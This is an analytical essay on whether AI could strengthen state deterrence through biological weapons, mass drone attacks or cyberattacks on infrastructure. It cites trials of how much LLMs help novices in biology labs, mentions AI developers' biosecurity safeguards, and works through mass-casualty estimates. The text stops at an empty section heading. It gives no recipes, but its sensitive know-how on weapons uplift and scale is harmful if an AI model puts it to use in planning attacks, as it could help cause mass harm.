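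Defensive biological research can be hard to distinguish from weapons work. In 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant capable of producing biological agents and had tested a bomblet of Soviet design. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal, but foreign governments had little basis for judging that claim. Some of the work had not been reported even to the National Security Council.

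The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials objected that the inspections would not be intrusive enough to catch cheating but would still put commercial and military secrets at risk. Supporters of inspections replied that even a low chance of discovery would deter cheating, because exposure would hurt a state more than the weapons would help it. Koblentz points out that this argument assumes states have little use for the weapons. A government that badly wanted them might accept the risk.

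Members have instead exchanged annual declarations about their activities since 1987. The commitment is political rather than legal, and many governments ignore it, though more than 110 submitted a declaration in 2024. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, published by INSS at the US National Defense University, adds that governments wrote the rules for state-run programmes in secure facilities, and that the technology has since advanced.

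A state that has joined the treaty banning biological weapons can't openly threaten to retaliate with them without admitting that it has broken the treaty, which makes them hard to use as a deterrent. A nuclear power can describe its missiles in a speech without admitting to a comparable violation.

### Which states stand accused today?

The U.S. State Department's 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, makes its most serious accusations against North Korea and Russia, concluding that both have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the convention. In its assessment, North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, which would fit the story of a secret deterrent in that decade. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, although President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and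 ordered it to end. It cites continuing renovation at a Defence Ministry institute that once developed viruses as weapons.

The findings on China and Iran are more tentative. The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but says it cannot tell whether China has eliminated it. It is also concerned about recent Chinese military research on toxins. It concludes that Iran's government still intends to do offensive research, and that legitimate laboratories could be used to produce weapons if the leadership demanded it. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to maintain that option.

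These are accusations by a rival government, and the public report contains only part of the evidence. Much of the case rests on missing declarations, old facilities and research with both civilian and military uses. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2005 the department named Cuba and Syria as well as the four countries above, and that a senior official called checking compliance with the treaty a "real challenge". Neither Cuba nor Syria appears in the biological weapons findings of the 2025 report.

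Russia also claims that laboratories in Ukraine developed components of biological weapons with American funding, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Ukraine denies it. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation, and that November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, released material describing about 40 American biological laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. This does not prove the Russian claim, because studying pathogens does not in itself breach the Biological Weapons Convention.

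European governments concluded in February 2026 that someone had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin, and the Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* treats the killing as state-sponsored. Even if a state did use a toxin to assassinate one person, that is not evidence that it could devastate another country in retaliation.

American officials are looking for ways to deter other states from using biological weapons. In March 2026 the National Defense University and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency presented a study on the subject to more than 100 officials and specialists, according to INSS's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence Rollout Event* (2026).

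None of the four governments on the State Department's current list says it has biological weapons. Three have nuclear weapons, so it is very hard to tell whether a suspected biological programme makes their opponents any more cautious. Suspicion alone might have some effect, as it did when German intelligence overestimated Allied preparations for gas warfare. But it also encourages an opponent to prepare. By 2003 the American military had spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating its personnel against anthrax, and only 83,000 of its 2.4 million members had completed the course.

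## What could AI change about biological weapons in the hands of states?

Most research on AI and biological weapons is about whether chatbots could help an amateur make one. Researchers have measured this in some detail, but their results are a poor guide to what a government could do. Deterrence between states depends on whether AI could give a government with trained scientists and its own laboratories a threat it did not already have.

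### Trials with novices

The strongest evidence comes from an eight-week randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use both the internet and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, without being taught how. The LLMs were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with their safety filters off.

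Four of the LLM users (5.2 percent) and five of the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. LLM users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that future studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance, which seems sensible given these numbers.

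The poor results were partly due to the LLMs. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models might therefore help novices more, even if their manual skills were no better.

Novices gain much more on tasks they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with LLMs gave answers 4.16 times as accurate as those of novices with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). On a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with LLMs 28 percent, while the latest models alone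 scored between 55 and 61 percent (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). The novices evidently failed to get many of the correct answers the models could give. Trained scientists would probably get more of them, because they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several AI developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help an amateur build a biological weapon. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two of these decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching a risk level that it defined by the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 in its own trial on acquiring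 biological weapons, and it activated stricter protections. Both companies were mainly worried about people who could not make such a weapon without help.

### What would trained scientists gain?

A government can hire virologists and give them years to practise. It also doesn't need a company's permission to use most biological AI tools, because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less than amateurs in relative terms because they start from a higher level. They think specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with expert staff, private data and automated laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a similar concern in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried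 should we be about AI biorisk?*, writing that experts "may be enabled to commit even larger-scale destruction than they could before".

States with a few good scientists but no large programme may have the most to gain from AI. Most state programmes of the twentieth century were small and never produced an effective weapon, while the Soviet one employed tens of thousands of people. If AI could do part of the work of missing specialists, more states might get as far as the Soviet Union did. More countries would then have biological weapons, but the weapons would be no more reliable than before. Progress might also be slow, because scientists seldom write down their hands-on knowledge. Vogel points out in *AI and bio threat assessments* that this knowledge was important in past state programmes as well as in terrorist ones.

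There is little public evidence that states are using AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one proposal was linked to a military research institute, although the grant application described the researchers as civilians. Anthropic's filter blocked that request. The company said it could not "assert that they intended harm", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports, and the same research could lead to a vaccine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that none of these cases involved its most capable models. According to The Washington Times (2025),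 the American government's 2025 arms compliance report said that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications. Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor the government report shows that AI has given a state a weapon it could not have made before.

Models trained directly on biological data may matter more to a state than chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" but thinks this could change as models built for biology develop, according to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Researchers have used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. However, Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish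 and experiments confirmed the result. They also stress that a new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

### The case for "genetic weapons"

The political scientist Yelena Biberman makes the boldest claims for these technologies. In *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, Biberman (2021) argues that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology are solving three old problems: turning an organism into a working weapon, delivering it, and confining its effects to the intended target. She writes that the result may be "assured, immediate, and massive", and could deter even a nuclear-armed country. She thinks the threat from "genetic weapons", her term for genetically engineered biological weapons, might be more potent than a nuclear one because national leaders could be among the victims.

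Biberman accepts Koblentz's view that older biological weapons could not reliably deter because their effects were too uncertain. She thinks new technology can remove that uncertainty, but much of her evidence concerns what might become possible. Some of her examples of delivery come from what she calls "speculative literature" about microscopic robots. She also concedes that most biological traits have a complex genetic basis, that making one specific change in an organism is still difficult, and that mass production is another obstacle. Five years after her article, the published record contains no AI-designed human pathogen.

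Selectivity is probably the weakest of Biberman's claims. As she acknowledges, human populations are far more alike than different, and they differ mainly in how common particular genetic variants are. Suppose that 60 percent of an enemy population of 50 million carries some variant, as does 5 percent of the attacker's own population of 100 million. A weapon that affected every carrier and nobody else would spare 20 million of the enemy and endanger 5 million of the attacker's citizens. No such weapon exists, and a real one would presumably be less exact.

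In a later essay, *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Biberman is more pessimistic. She argues that genetic weapons would be nearly impossible to deter, because they could take countless forms and a victim might not detect an attack or know who was responsible. This is compatible with her earlier view, since a weapon could be hard to deter when a state uses it secretly and still be frightening when a state openly threatens to use it. But a state that relies on retaliation wants its enemy to know exactly who will retaliate and why, so it gains little from the secrecy that makes these weapons attractive to an aggressor.

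### From design to effect

Biberman quotes a prominent sceptic, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that weapons made from living material will always be "captive to the complexity of living systems". Organisms evolve, acquire new properties and react to how people handle them. AI can help scientists understand some of this complexity, but being able to predict how a protein folds is not enough to predict how an epidemic will affect a country.

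Scientists can check the first kind of prediction in a laboratory. The second also depends on how people behave, how quickly doctors notice an outbreak and how the government responds. Data from natural epidemics would help, but nobody has comparable data on a large modern attack, and a state cannot rehearse one.

The treaty banning biological weapons makes testing harder still. *Bio hazards*, an article on the evidence about AI and biological risk, reports that a Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences on a computer to study weaknesses in safety screening. The team made none of them after being warned that doing so might look like weapons development. A government willing to break the treaty could go further in secret, but it would still have to stop well short of a realistic test. The article also notes that no study has examined whether AI could help sustain production long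 enough to make a weapon at scale.

Biberman suggests that future weapons might avoid the problem of evolution by combining biological and artificial parts and not being alive at all. They would not mutate, and might not reproduce, so their behaviour would be easier to predict. This seems right, but an agent that can't reproduce can't spread, so its user would have to get it to every victim. Contagion might allow a small biological arsenal to do enormous damage, and it is also a large part of what makes the damage unpredictable. It is hard to see how a designer could remove that unpredictability without also losing the ability to do enormous damage with a small arsenal.

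Better forecasting would not solve the timing problem either, since a retaliating government might be unable to wait for favorable conditions.

### Mirror life

Mirror life would be much more destructive than any past biological weapon, if the fears about it are justified. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth mostly uses one version of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite versions. Scientists suspect that immune systems might fail to detect it, so it could spread as an infection or as an invasive species that disrupts ecosystems. Chan and colleagues recount that in December 2024, scientists called for a moratorium on mirror-life research until they understood the risks better.

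Nobody has made a mirror organism, but scientists estimate that mirror bacteria may become possible within decades. AI could shorten that time, although current models predict mirror components poorly because they have so little training data.

If such an organism worked as feared, it could do more damage than any nuclear arsenal, but that does not make it a good deterrent. An organism that spread through ecosystems would not stop at the enemy's border, so a government that released it could destroy whatever remained of its own country. An enemy might reasonably doubt that any government would do so. Even a slight chance of release might still frighten some governments, much as Martin argued about ordinary biological weapons, but only if they believed their opponent was reckless or already doomed.

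### Would retaliation become assured?

The formula for expected retaliation helps separate these possibilities. The first row below repeats the illustrative biological force from the previous section, facing an attacker that has prepared its population. The other rows show what AI might change.

| | a | s | p | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10U | about 0.23U |
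| Twice as destructive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20U | 0.45U |
| Harder to prepare against | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10U | 1.35U |

Doubling D still leaves L at less than half of U. Reaching U through greater destructiveness alone would take a D of about 44U. By McNamara's yardstick, U is roughly a quarter of a country's population, so 44U is far more people than any country has. A nuclear force can have a very large D because it has many spare warheads, and each one that survives can do damage even if others fail. Adding more of the same pathogen protects much less against failure, because a vaccine that works against some of the stock probably works against all of it.

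More predictable effects would answer part of Koblentz's objection that a state cannot count on biological weapons, but they could also weaken the threat. Martin's argument depends on an enemy fearing a small chance of catastrophe. If better models showed that a reprisal would almost certainly do about 0.23U of damage, an aggressor could plan around it. Predictability strengthens the threat only if the predicted damage is high and the enemy believes the prediction. A secret computer simulation could convince no one except the government that ran it.

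A more selective weapon would not raise D, and might lower it by sparing part of the enemy population. It would mainly affect *a*, because a government with less to fear for its own people would be more willing to carry out its threat.

The most important change would be to make a weapon harder to prepare against. If AI let a state develop many different agents, an enemy planning to start a war would not know which vaccines or drugs to prepare. In the table, this returns *p* to its value against an unprepared population and raises L above U. This is the best reason to think that AI could give a state a more serious biological deterrent, though the enemy could also use AI to develop treatments faster. Having more kinds of agent might also make a reprisal less likely to fail completely, but the state would never have seen any of them work.

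## Could mass drone attacks destroy a society?

Armed drones avoid several problems that make biological weapons hard to rely on. They do their damage at once, they do not spread after an attack, and a government can test them openly. Russia and Ukraine have bombarded each other with drones for years, so there is far more evidence about what drone attacks do to a country than about what an engineered pathogen would do.

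### How a swarm differs from a mass of drones

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) defines a drone swarm as several unmanned vehicles or weapons that share an objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. If the swarm loses a member, the others can rearrange themselves without human instructions. He calls a group without this communication "drones en masse". People coordinate these drones during the flight or by programming them beforehand.

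A person can follow only so many aircraft at once, so a very large attack with uncoordinated drones has to be fairly simple. A swarm could behave in more complicated ways, but it gives defenders more to attack, because they can jam the links between the drones or exploit flaws in their software. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense announced that it had tested a swarm of 103 small unarmed drones. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, that Israel used swarms in Gaza in May 2021 to find and strike targets.

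The raids on Ukraine and Russia are far larger, but they are massed one-way attacks, in which each drone flies to a target and explodes. Many of the Russian drones are Shaheds, originally an Iranian design. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2026), a Ukrainian official says American efforts to cut off supplies of AI modules have probably kept Russia from using AI widely in its Shaheds. A true swarm might get more drones past the defences than these raids do.

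### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can multiply their effect by launching more of them. A million rifles can kill many people only if a million soldiers carry them and a state supports the soldiers. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argues that a million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. Synced (2017), a technology news site, quotes him as saying that small drones costing $20 to $50 each could, in truckload quantities, "wipe out a medium-sized city."

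Kallenborn reaches a similar conclusion about armed, fully autonomous swarms, since a big enough swarm could pass any threshold for mass casualties. He accepts that a swarm under human control is no more indiscriminate than other long-range weapons, but he expects the largest swarms to choose their own targets because no team of operators could keep track of tens of thousands of drones. In 2020, he doubted that software would soon tell soldiers from civilians reliably. But the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus said in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* that it was unclear whether small anti-personnel weapons were on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

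Russell's argument is strongest on the number of people needed to control the weapons. Even if an attacker does not need an army, it still needs an industry to build a million drones, transport them and launch them near their targets.

Even if armed swarms count as weapons of mass destruction, they may not deter well. Kallenborn himself calls them "likely to be a poor strategic deterrent", because a deterrent has to be reliable and there are many ways to stop a drone. By the time of his study, a research centre had counted 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones. He does see one advantage over nuclear weapons, since a state could vary the size of an attack and so control how far a crisis escalates.

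Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could soon kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They start from an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If a small lethal drone costs $100 and half of them succeed, an attack causing 100,000 casualties takes 200,000 drones. Doubling the price to allow for delivery makes the total $40 million. That is close to the $48.5 million they give as the cost of one American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads, which could do far more damage. They conclude that swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though "not dramatically so".

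They thought production was a more serious limit, citing a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

### Has production overtaken this reply?

The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Russia launched 8,150 drones in May 2026, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian air defence intercepted almost 92% of drones during large-scale attacks* (2026). Some were decoys, but the total for that month is still four times what Jane's had expected the world to buy in ten years.

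Total drone output is far higher, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies use huge numbers of small drones at the front. Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. China publishes no comparable military figure, but its companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and supply many of the parts that Russia and Ukraine use. Governments have reasons to exaggerate these totals, which combine very different types of drone.

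If it took ten drones to kill one person, a million deaths would require 10 million drones, or a little over two years of purchases at Ukraine's planned 2025 rate. The production limit that Maas and his colleagues relied on has therefore largely disappeared, at least for their threshold of a million deaths. But most of the drones in these totals are short-range battlefield weapons that could not reach a distant country unless somebody carried them there. A drone that can fly hundreds of kilometres with a useful warhead costs tens of thousands of dollars. Maas and his colleagues acknowledge that their cost comparison barely addresses delivery.

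### What the largest raids have done

Russia launched its largest drone attack so far on 13 and 14 May 2026, using 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, says that the drone count includes decoys and that the main targets were infrastructure, industry and logistics. The attack lasted more than 30 hours. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 92% of drones amid intensified aerial attacks* reports that Ukraine intercepted 93 percent of the drones and 72 percent of the missiles.

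The missiles and the drones that got through damaged more than 180 sites, including over 50 residential buildings, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). The attack killed 24 people in Kyiv. An earlier daytime wave of more than 800 drones had killed at least 14 people across the country, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia launches over 800 drones in daytime mass attack on Ukraine* (2026). If the two figures do not overlap, at least 38 people died, or about one for every 41 drones launched. Missiles probably caused some of those deaths, in which case drones alone killed fewer people per launch.

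On the second night, missiles were much more likely than drones to reach a target. Militarnyi's *Russia Fires 56 Missiles and 675 Drones at Ukraine* (2026) reports that 15 of the 56 missiles (about 27 percent) hit, compared with 23 of the 675 drones (about 3 percent).

Ukraine has meanwhile built up a long-range force of its own, and in March 2026 it launched more long-range drones than Russia for the first time. Russia's defence ministry said it intercepted 1,336 drones on the night of 16 November. That raid wounded nine people in Russia, according to Head Topics' *Russia Says It Intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian Drones in Record Attack*. The Irish Times' *Russian attacks kill at least four in Ukraine* (2026) reported that at the end of the month, Russia claimed to have shot down 1,000 drones for a second night running. Russia seldom discloses how many drones got through or what they hit, so its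 figures don't show what share it intercepted.

High interception rates may not last, because Russia now uses more jet-powered drones, which are faster. Ukraine stopped 29 of the 36 jet-powered drones in a raid on the night of 2 December, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026). The following night, it had stopped 39 of 51 by morning, according to enikos.gr. Both rates are well below the 92 percent for all drones in May, but two nights are a small sample, and defenders are also adapting.

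### How many drones would assured destruction take?

McNamara's later threshold for unacceptable damage started at a fifth of the population, or 66 million people in a country of 330 million. The table gives illustrative estimates of how many drones it would take to kill that many people under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate: 2 drones per death, $100 each, doubled for delivery | 132 million | about $26 billion |
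| 10 drones per death, $500 each | 660 million | $330 billion |
| 41 drones per death, as in Russia's largest raid, $500 each | about 2.7 billion | about $1.4 trillion |

The top row counts all of Aguirre's casualties as deaths. The bottom row underestimates how deadly a weapon built to kill people would be, because Russia aimed mainly at infrastructure. It also underestimates the price, since long-range drones cost far more than $500.

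The middle row's assumptions already favor the attacker. If defenders stop 92 percent of the drones, the 8 percent that arrive would each have to kill 1.25 people on average. If defenders stopped 96 percent and nothing else changed, the attacker would need twice as many drones.

The ratio would also change during an attack. People would take shelter or leave the cities, as they did in the Blitz, so later drones would hit fewer people. But an enormous attack might exhaust the defences and let a larger share of the drones through. Nobody has launched an attack near this scale, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

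A great power might be able to afford the $330 billion, which is roughly a third of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Production and delivery are harder obstacles. At 4 million drones a year, building 660 million would take 165 years. If each weighed only a kilogram, the force would weigh 660,000 tonnes, and the attacker would have to get it within range of tens of millions of people without the victim noticing or responding. A nuclear-armed submarine can threaten comparable losses with a small number of missiles.

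### Damage to energy and industry

A state would need far fewer drones to threaten another country's economy than to kill a fifth of its people. Modern societies concentrate electricity and fuel production in relatively few large installations. Damage to one can affect hundreds of thousands of people, and repairs take far longer than the attack.

Russia's raid of 3–4 December 2026 used only 71 drones. They struck a power plant in the Kharkiv region and high-voltage substations in two other regions, according to UNN's *Russia launched massive attack on energy infrastructure and struck logistics facilities* (2026), and four regions partly lost power. The grid was already damaged, and cold weather had raised demand. Ukraine's energy minister said Russia had hit energy facilities more than 40 times in the first three days of December and that the grid was working at its limits.

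Ukraine has similarly attacked Russia's oil industry. In November, Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that Ukrainian attacks had disabled more than 55 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Nobody could verify that figure independently, according to Associated Press' *Russia says its air defenses intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). Putin said in October that the strikes had cost Russia about 1 percent of its gross domestic product. Each leader has an interest in his own version, but both figures could be true, because a country can lose much of one industry and still limit the wider damage by repairing plants, rationing fuel or buying it abroad. The other part of McNamara's later yardstick, the destruction of half of Soviet industry, would have been a much larger loss.

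Neither campaign has forced its target to give in. Ukraine has endured attacks on its cities and power grid for nearly five years, and its government and army still function. In June 2026 Zelensky ordered a 40-day campaign aimed at "compelling (Russia) to end the war", according to the Associated Press article *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia* (2026). More than five months later the two countries were still fighting.

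Other countries might not withstand such attacks as Ukraine has. Ukraine's allies have supplied money, air defences and repair equipment, and the damage has mostly come in stages, which has given Ukraine time to repair some of it. A single attack that disabled most of a national grid in midwinter could be much worse. Ukrainians also believe they are fighting for their country's survival, which gives them a strong reason to endure the hardship.

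A government deciding whether to start a war might be easier to influence than one already fighting, because it can still avoid the damage by staying at peace. Drones that could not make Ukraine surrender might therefore still deter an attack that promised only modest gains. The war in Ukraine has not tested this, since Russia invaded before Ukraine had a large long-range drone force. The war has made both countries vulnerable to each other's attacks, but both have been willing to endure the damage.

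### Operation Spiderweb

A few drones can also do a great deal of damage if they start close to a valuable target. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in lorries. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare and had used 117 drones, each with its own operator.

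The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers, and to have caused $7 billion of damage. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks in five regions. It admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two of them, Murmansk and Irkutsk, and said its forces had repelled the attacks in the other three.

Outside estimates were lower than Ukraine's. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite images showed roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Even by the lower estimates, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds the types of bomber involved.

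The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces and were also used to attack Ukrainian cities, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin observe more generally that using emerging technologies on the battlefield has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. The attack also did not make Russia stop its bombing. Spiderweb shows that drones can destroy expensive weapons parked in the open, but ruining a society is a very different task.

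### Israel's drones inside Iran

Less than two weeks later, on 13 June 2025, Israel opened a twelve-day war with Iran, partly with drones launched from inside the country. Israeli officials said that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had spent a long time smuggling in weapons and had set up a drone base near Tehran. They said the drones struck missile launchers that threatened Israel, while other weapons hidden in Iran attacked air defences and helped clear the way for Israeli aircraft.

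The Mossad released video that it said showed some of these strikes. During the war, Iranian authorities announced that they had found drone workshops and vehicles carrying drones, and arrested suspected Israeli agents. These announcements support the claim that Israel was operating drones inside Iran, but they do not confirm every detail of the Israeli account. About 200 Israeli aircraft took part in the opening attack, and the public evidence does not show how much of the damage to launchers and air defences came from the hidden drones.

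The operation did not stop Iran from firing hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in retaliation over the following days. As in Spiderweb, the attacker used drones against particular military targets and depended on surprise. It is harder to know whether a state could keep such launch sites hidden for years, as a reserve for retaliation, than whether it could use them once.

### What would automated factories change?

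Automated factories could remove much of the labour needed to build drones and perhaps make very large stockpiles possible. If a country made 4 million drones in the first year and then doubled its output every year, it would have made 4 × (2ⁿ − 1) million after *n* years. The total would be 508 million after seven years, pass 660 million during the eighth, and reach just over a billion by the end of that year.

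Real factories would also need motors, batteries, computer chips and explosives, so automating final assembly would not be enough. Drones and defences are changing quickly, so an attacker might have to use much of its stockpile before it became obsolete. Kallenborn also expects more capable swarms to cost more per drone, which would offset some of the savings from automation.

In the formula for expected retaliation, automation would mainly raise *D*, the damage at full strength. It would raise *p*, the share that gets through, only a little if the other side could also automate interceptor production. The attacker would gain an advantage only if adding drones remained cheaper than adding the means to stop them.

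A drone force of this size would also need far more autonomy than today's drones have. Spiderweb had one operator for every drone, and no country could find 660 million operators. Software would have to choose most of the targets, which would make mistakes harder to contain.

Automated factories might be more useful for sustaining a long campaign against energy and industry, which needs thousands of drones a month rather than hundreds of millions. But a state that relied on new production to retaliate would have to protect its factories during the war. Ukrainian forces say they are trying to hit the plants that make Russia's weapons.

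## Could attacks on automated infrastructure and industry cripple a state?

A state may be able to shut down another country's power station by attacking the computers that run it, instead of hitting it with drones or missiles. A modern economy has thousands of possible targets for such attacks. Whether they could ruin a country depends mostly on how long the damage would last.

### How a digital attack causes damage

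An attacker first has to get into a network, for example through a stolen password or a software flaw. It then has to stay unnoticed while it learns how the system works. Some governments keep hidden footholds in a rival's networks for later use, which specialists call pre-positioned access. Finally, the attacker has to disrupt a process that people or machines depend on.

The hardest step in an attack on industry is often the last one, damaging the equipment. A utility's office network handles email and bills, while separate control systems, known as operational technology, open the valves and switch the power. An intruder in the office network can steal or erase data but cannot necessarily touch the machinery. To break equipment, an attacker usually has to reach the control systems and understand the physical process well enough to get past its safety devices. Sometimes, however, an attack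 on office computers leads the victim to shut down its own machinery. Colonial Pipeline did this in May 2021, closing its main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days after criminals attacked its office computers.

Attacks usually cause lasting damage only if they break equipment. If an attack just switches machines off or wipes the computers that control them, operators can run the plant by hand or restore the software from backups, often within hours or days. But a large transformer that has burned out may take more than a year to replace. Computer commands alone can destroy equipment, as the Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when it wrecked a diesel generator in a test.

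### What past attacks achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and allegedly developed jointly by the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Trinkunas and Lin cite Stuxnet as evidence that cyberweapons can have physical effects.

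On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Power returned within about six hours, largely because crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had probably also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, which could have led to lasting damage. The United States blames Russian military intelligence for both attacks.

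Russia has since done far more damage to the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones. It also kept attempting cyberattacks, and in April 2022 Ukraine said it had stopped another one on its grid. But a government that could reliably black out its enemy with cyberattacks would have less need to launch thousands of drones at the grid.

The most worrying case for the United States is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the agencies said the group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and that they believed it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denies involvement, and the group has so far caused no known disruption. The intrusions are good evidence that a state can get into such networks and stay there, but they do not show how much damage it could do.

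Cyberattacks on American infrastructure have otherwise done fairly little damage. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a blog post based largely on official documents, finds that none has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to anyone's tap. When hackers took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water station in 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. In January 2024, intruders made a Texas water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. Attacks have become more frequent since the United States went to war with Iran. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* mentions a July 2026 attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota that showed signs of Iranian involvement.

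### Why sceptics expect severe attacks to be rare

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no known cyberattack had amounted to an act of war, and that such attacks were more accurately called sabotage, espionage or subversion. He and Peter McBurney had also argued that the more destructive a cyberweapon is, the more its makers need to know about the target, and the fewer other targets it will work on. Stuxnet, for example, spread to many computers but did physical damage only at the plant its makers had designed it for.

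Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that few states have built an effective military cyber force because skilled people and a capable organisation are harder to acquire than software. He has also stressed that cyberweapons can expire quickly, since the victim may fix the flaw an attack depends on. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021) that attackers who want more speed, intensity or control usually have to give up some of the other two.

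These limits are worse for a state that wants to retaliate. According to Trinkunas and Lin, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. In both cases it could choose the date and prepare, and it also used conventional forces. A retaliating state could use only the access that still worked that day.

Part of the sceptical argument depends on expertise being scarce and operations being slow. AI could undermine both assumptions.

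### What AI models can do in tests

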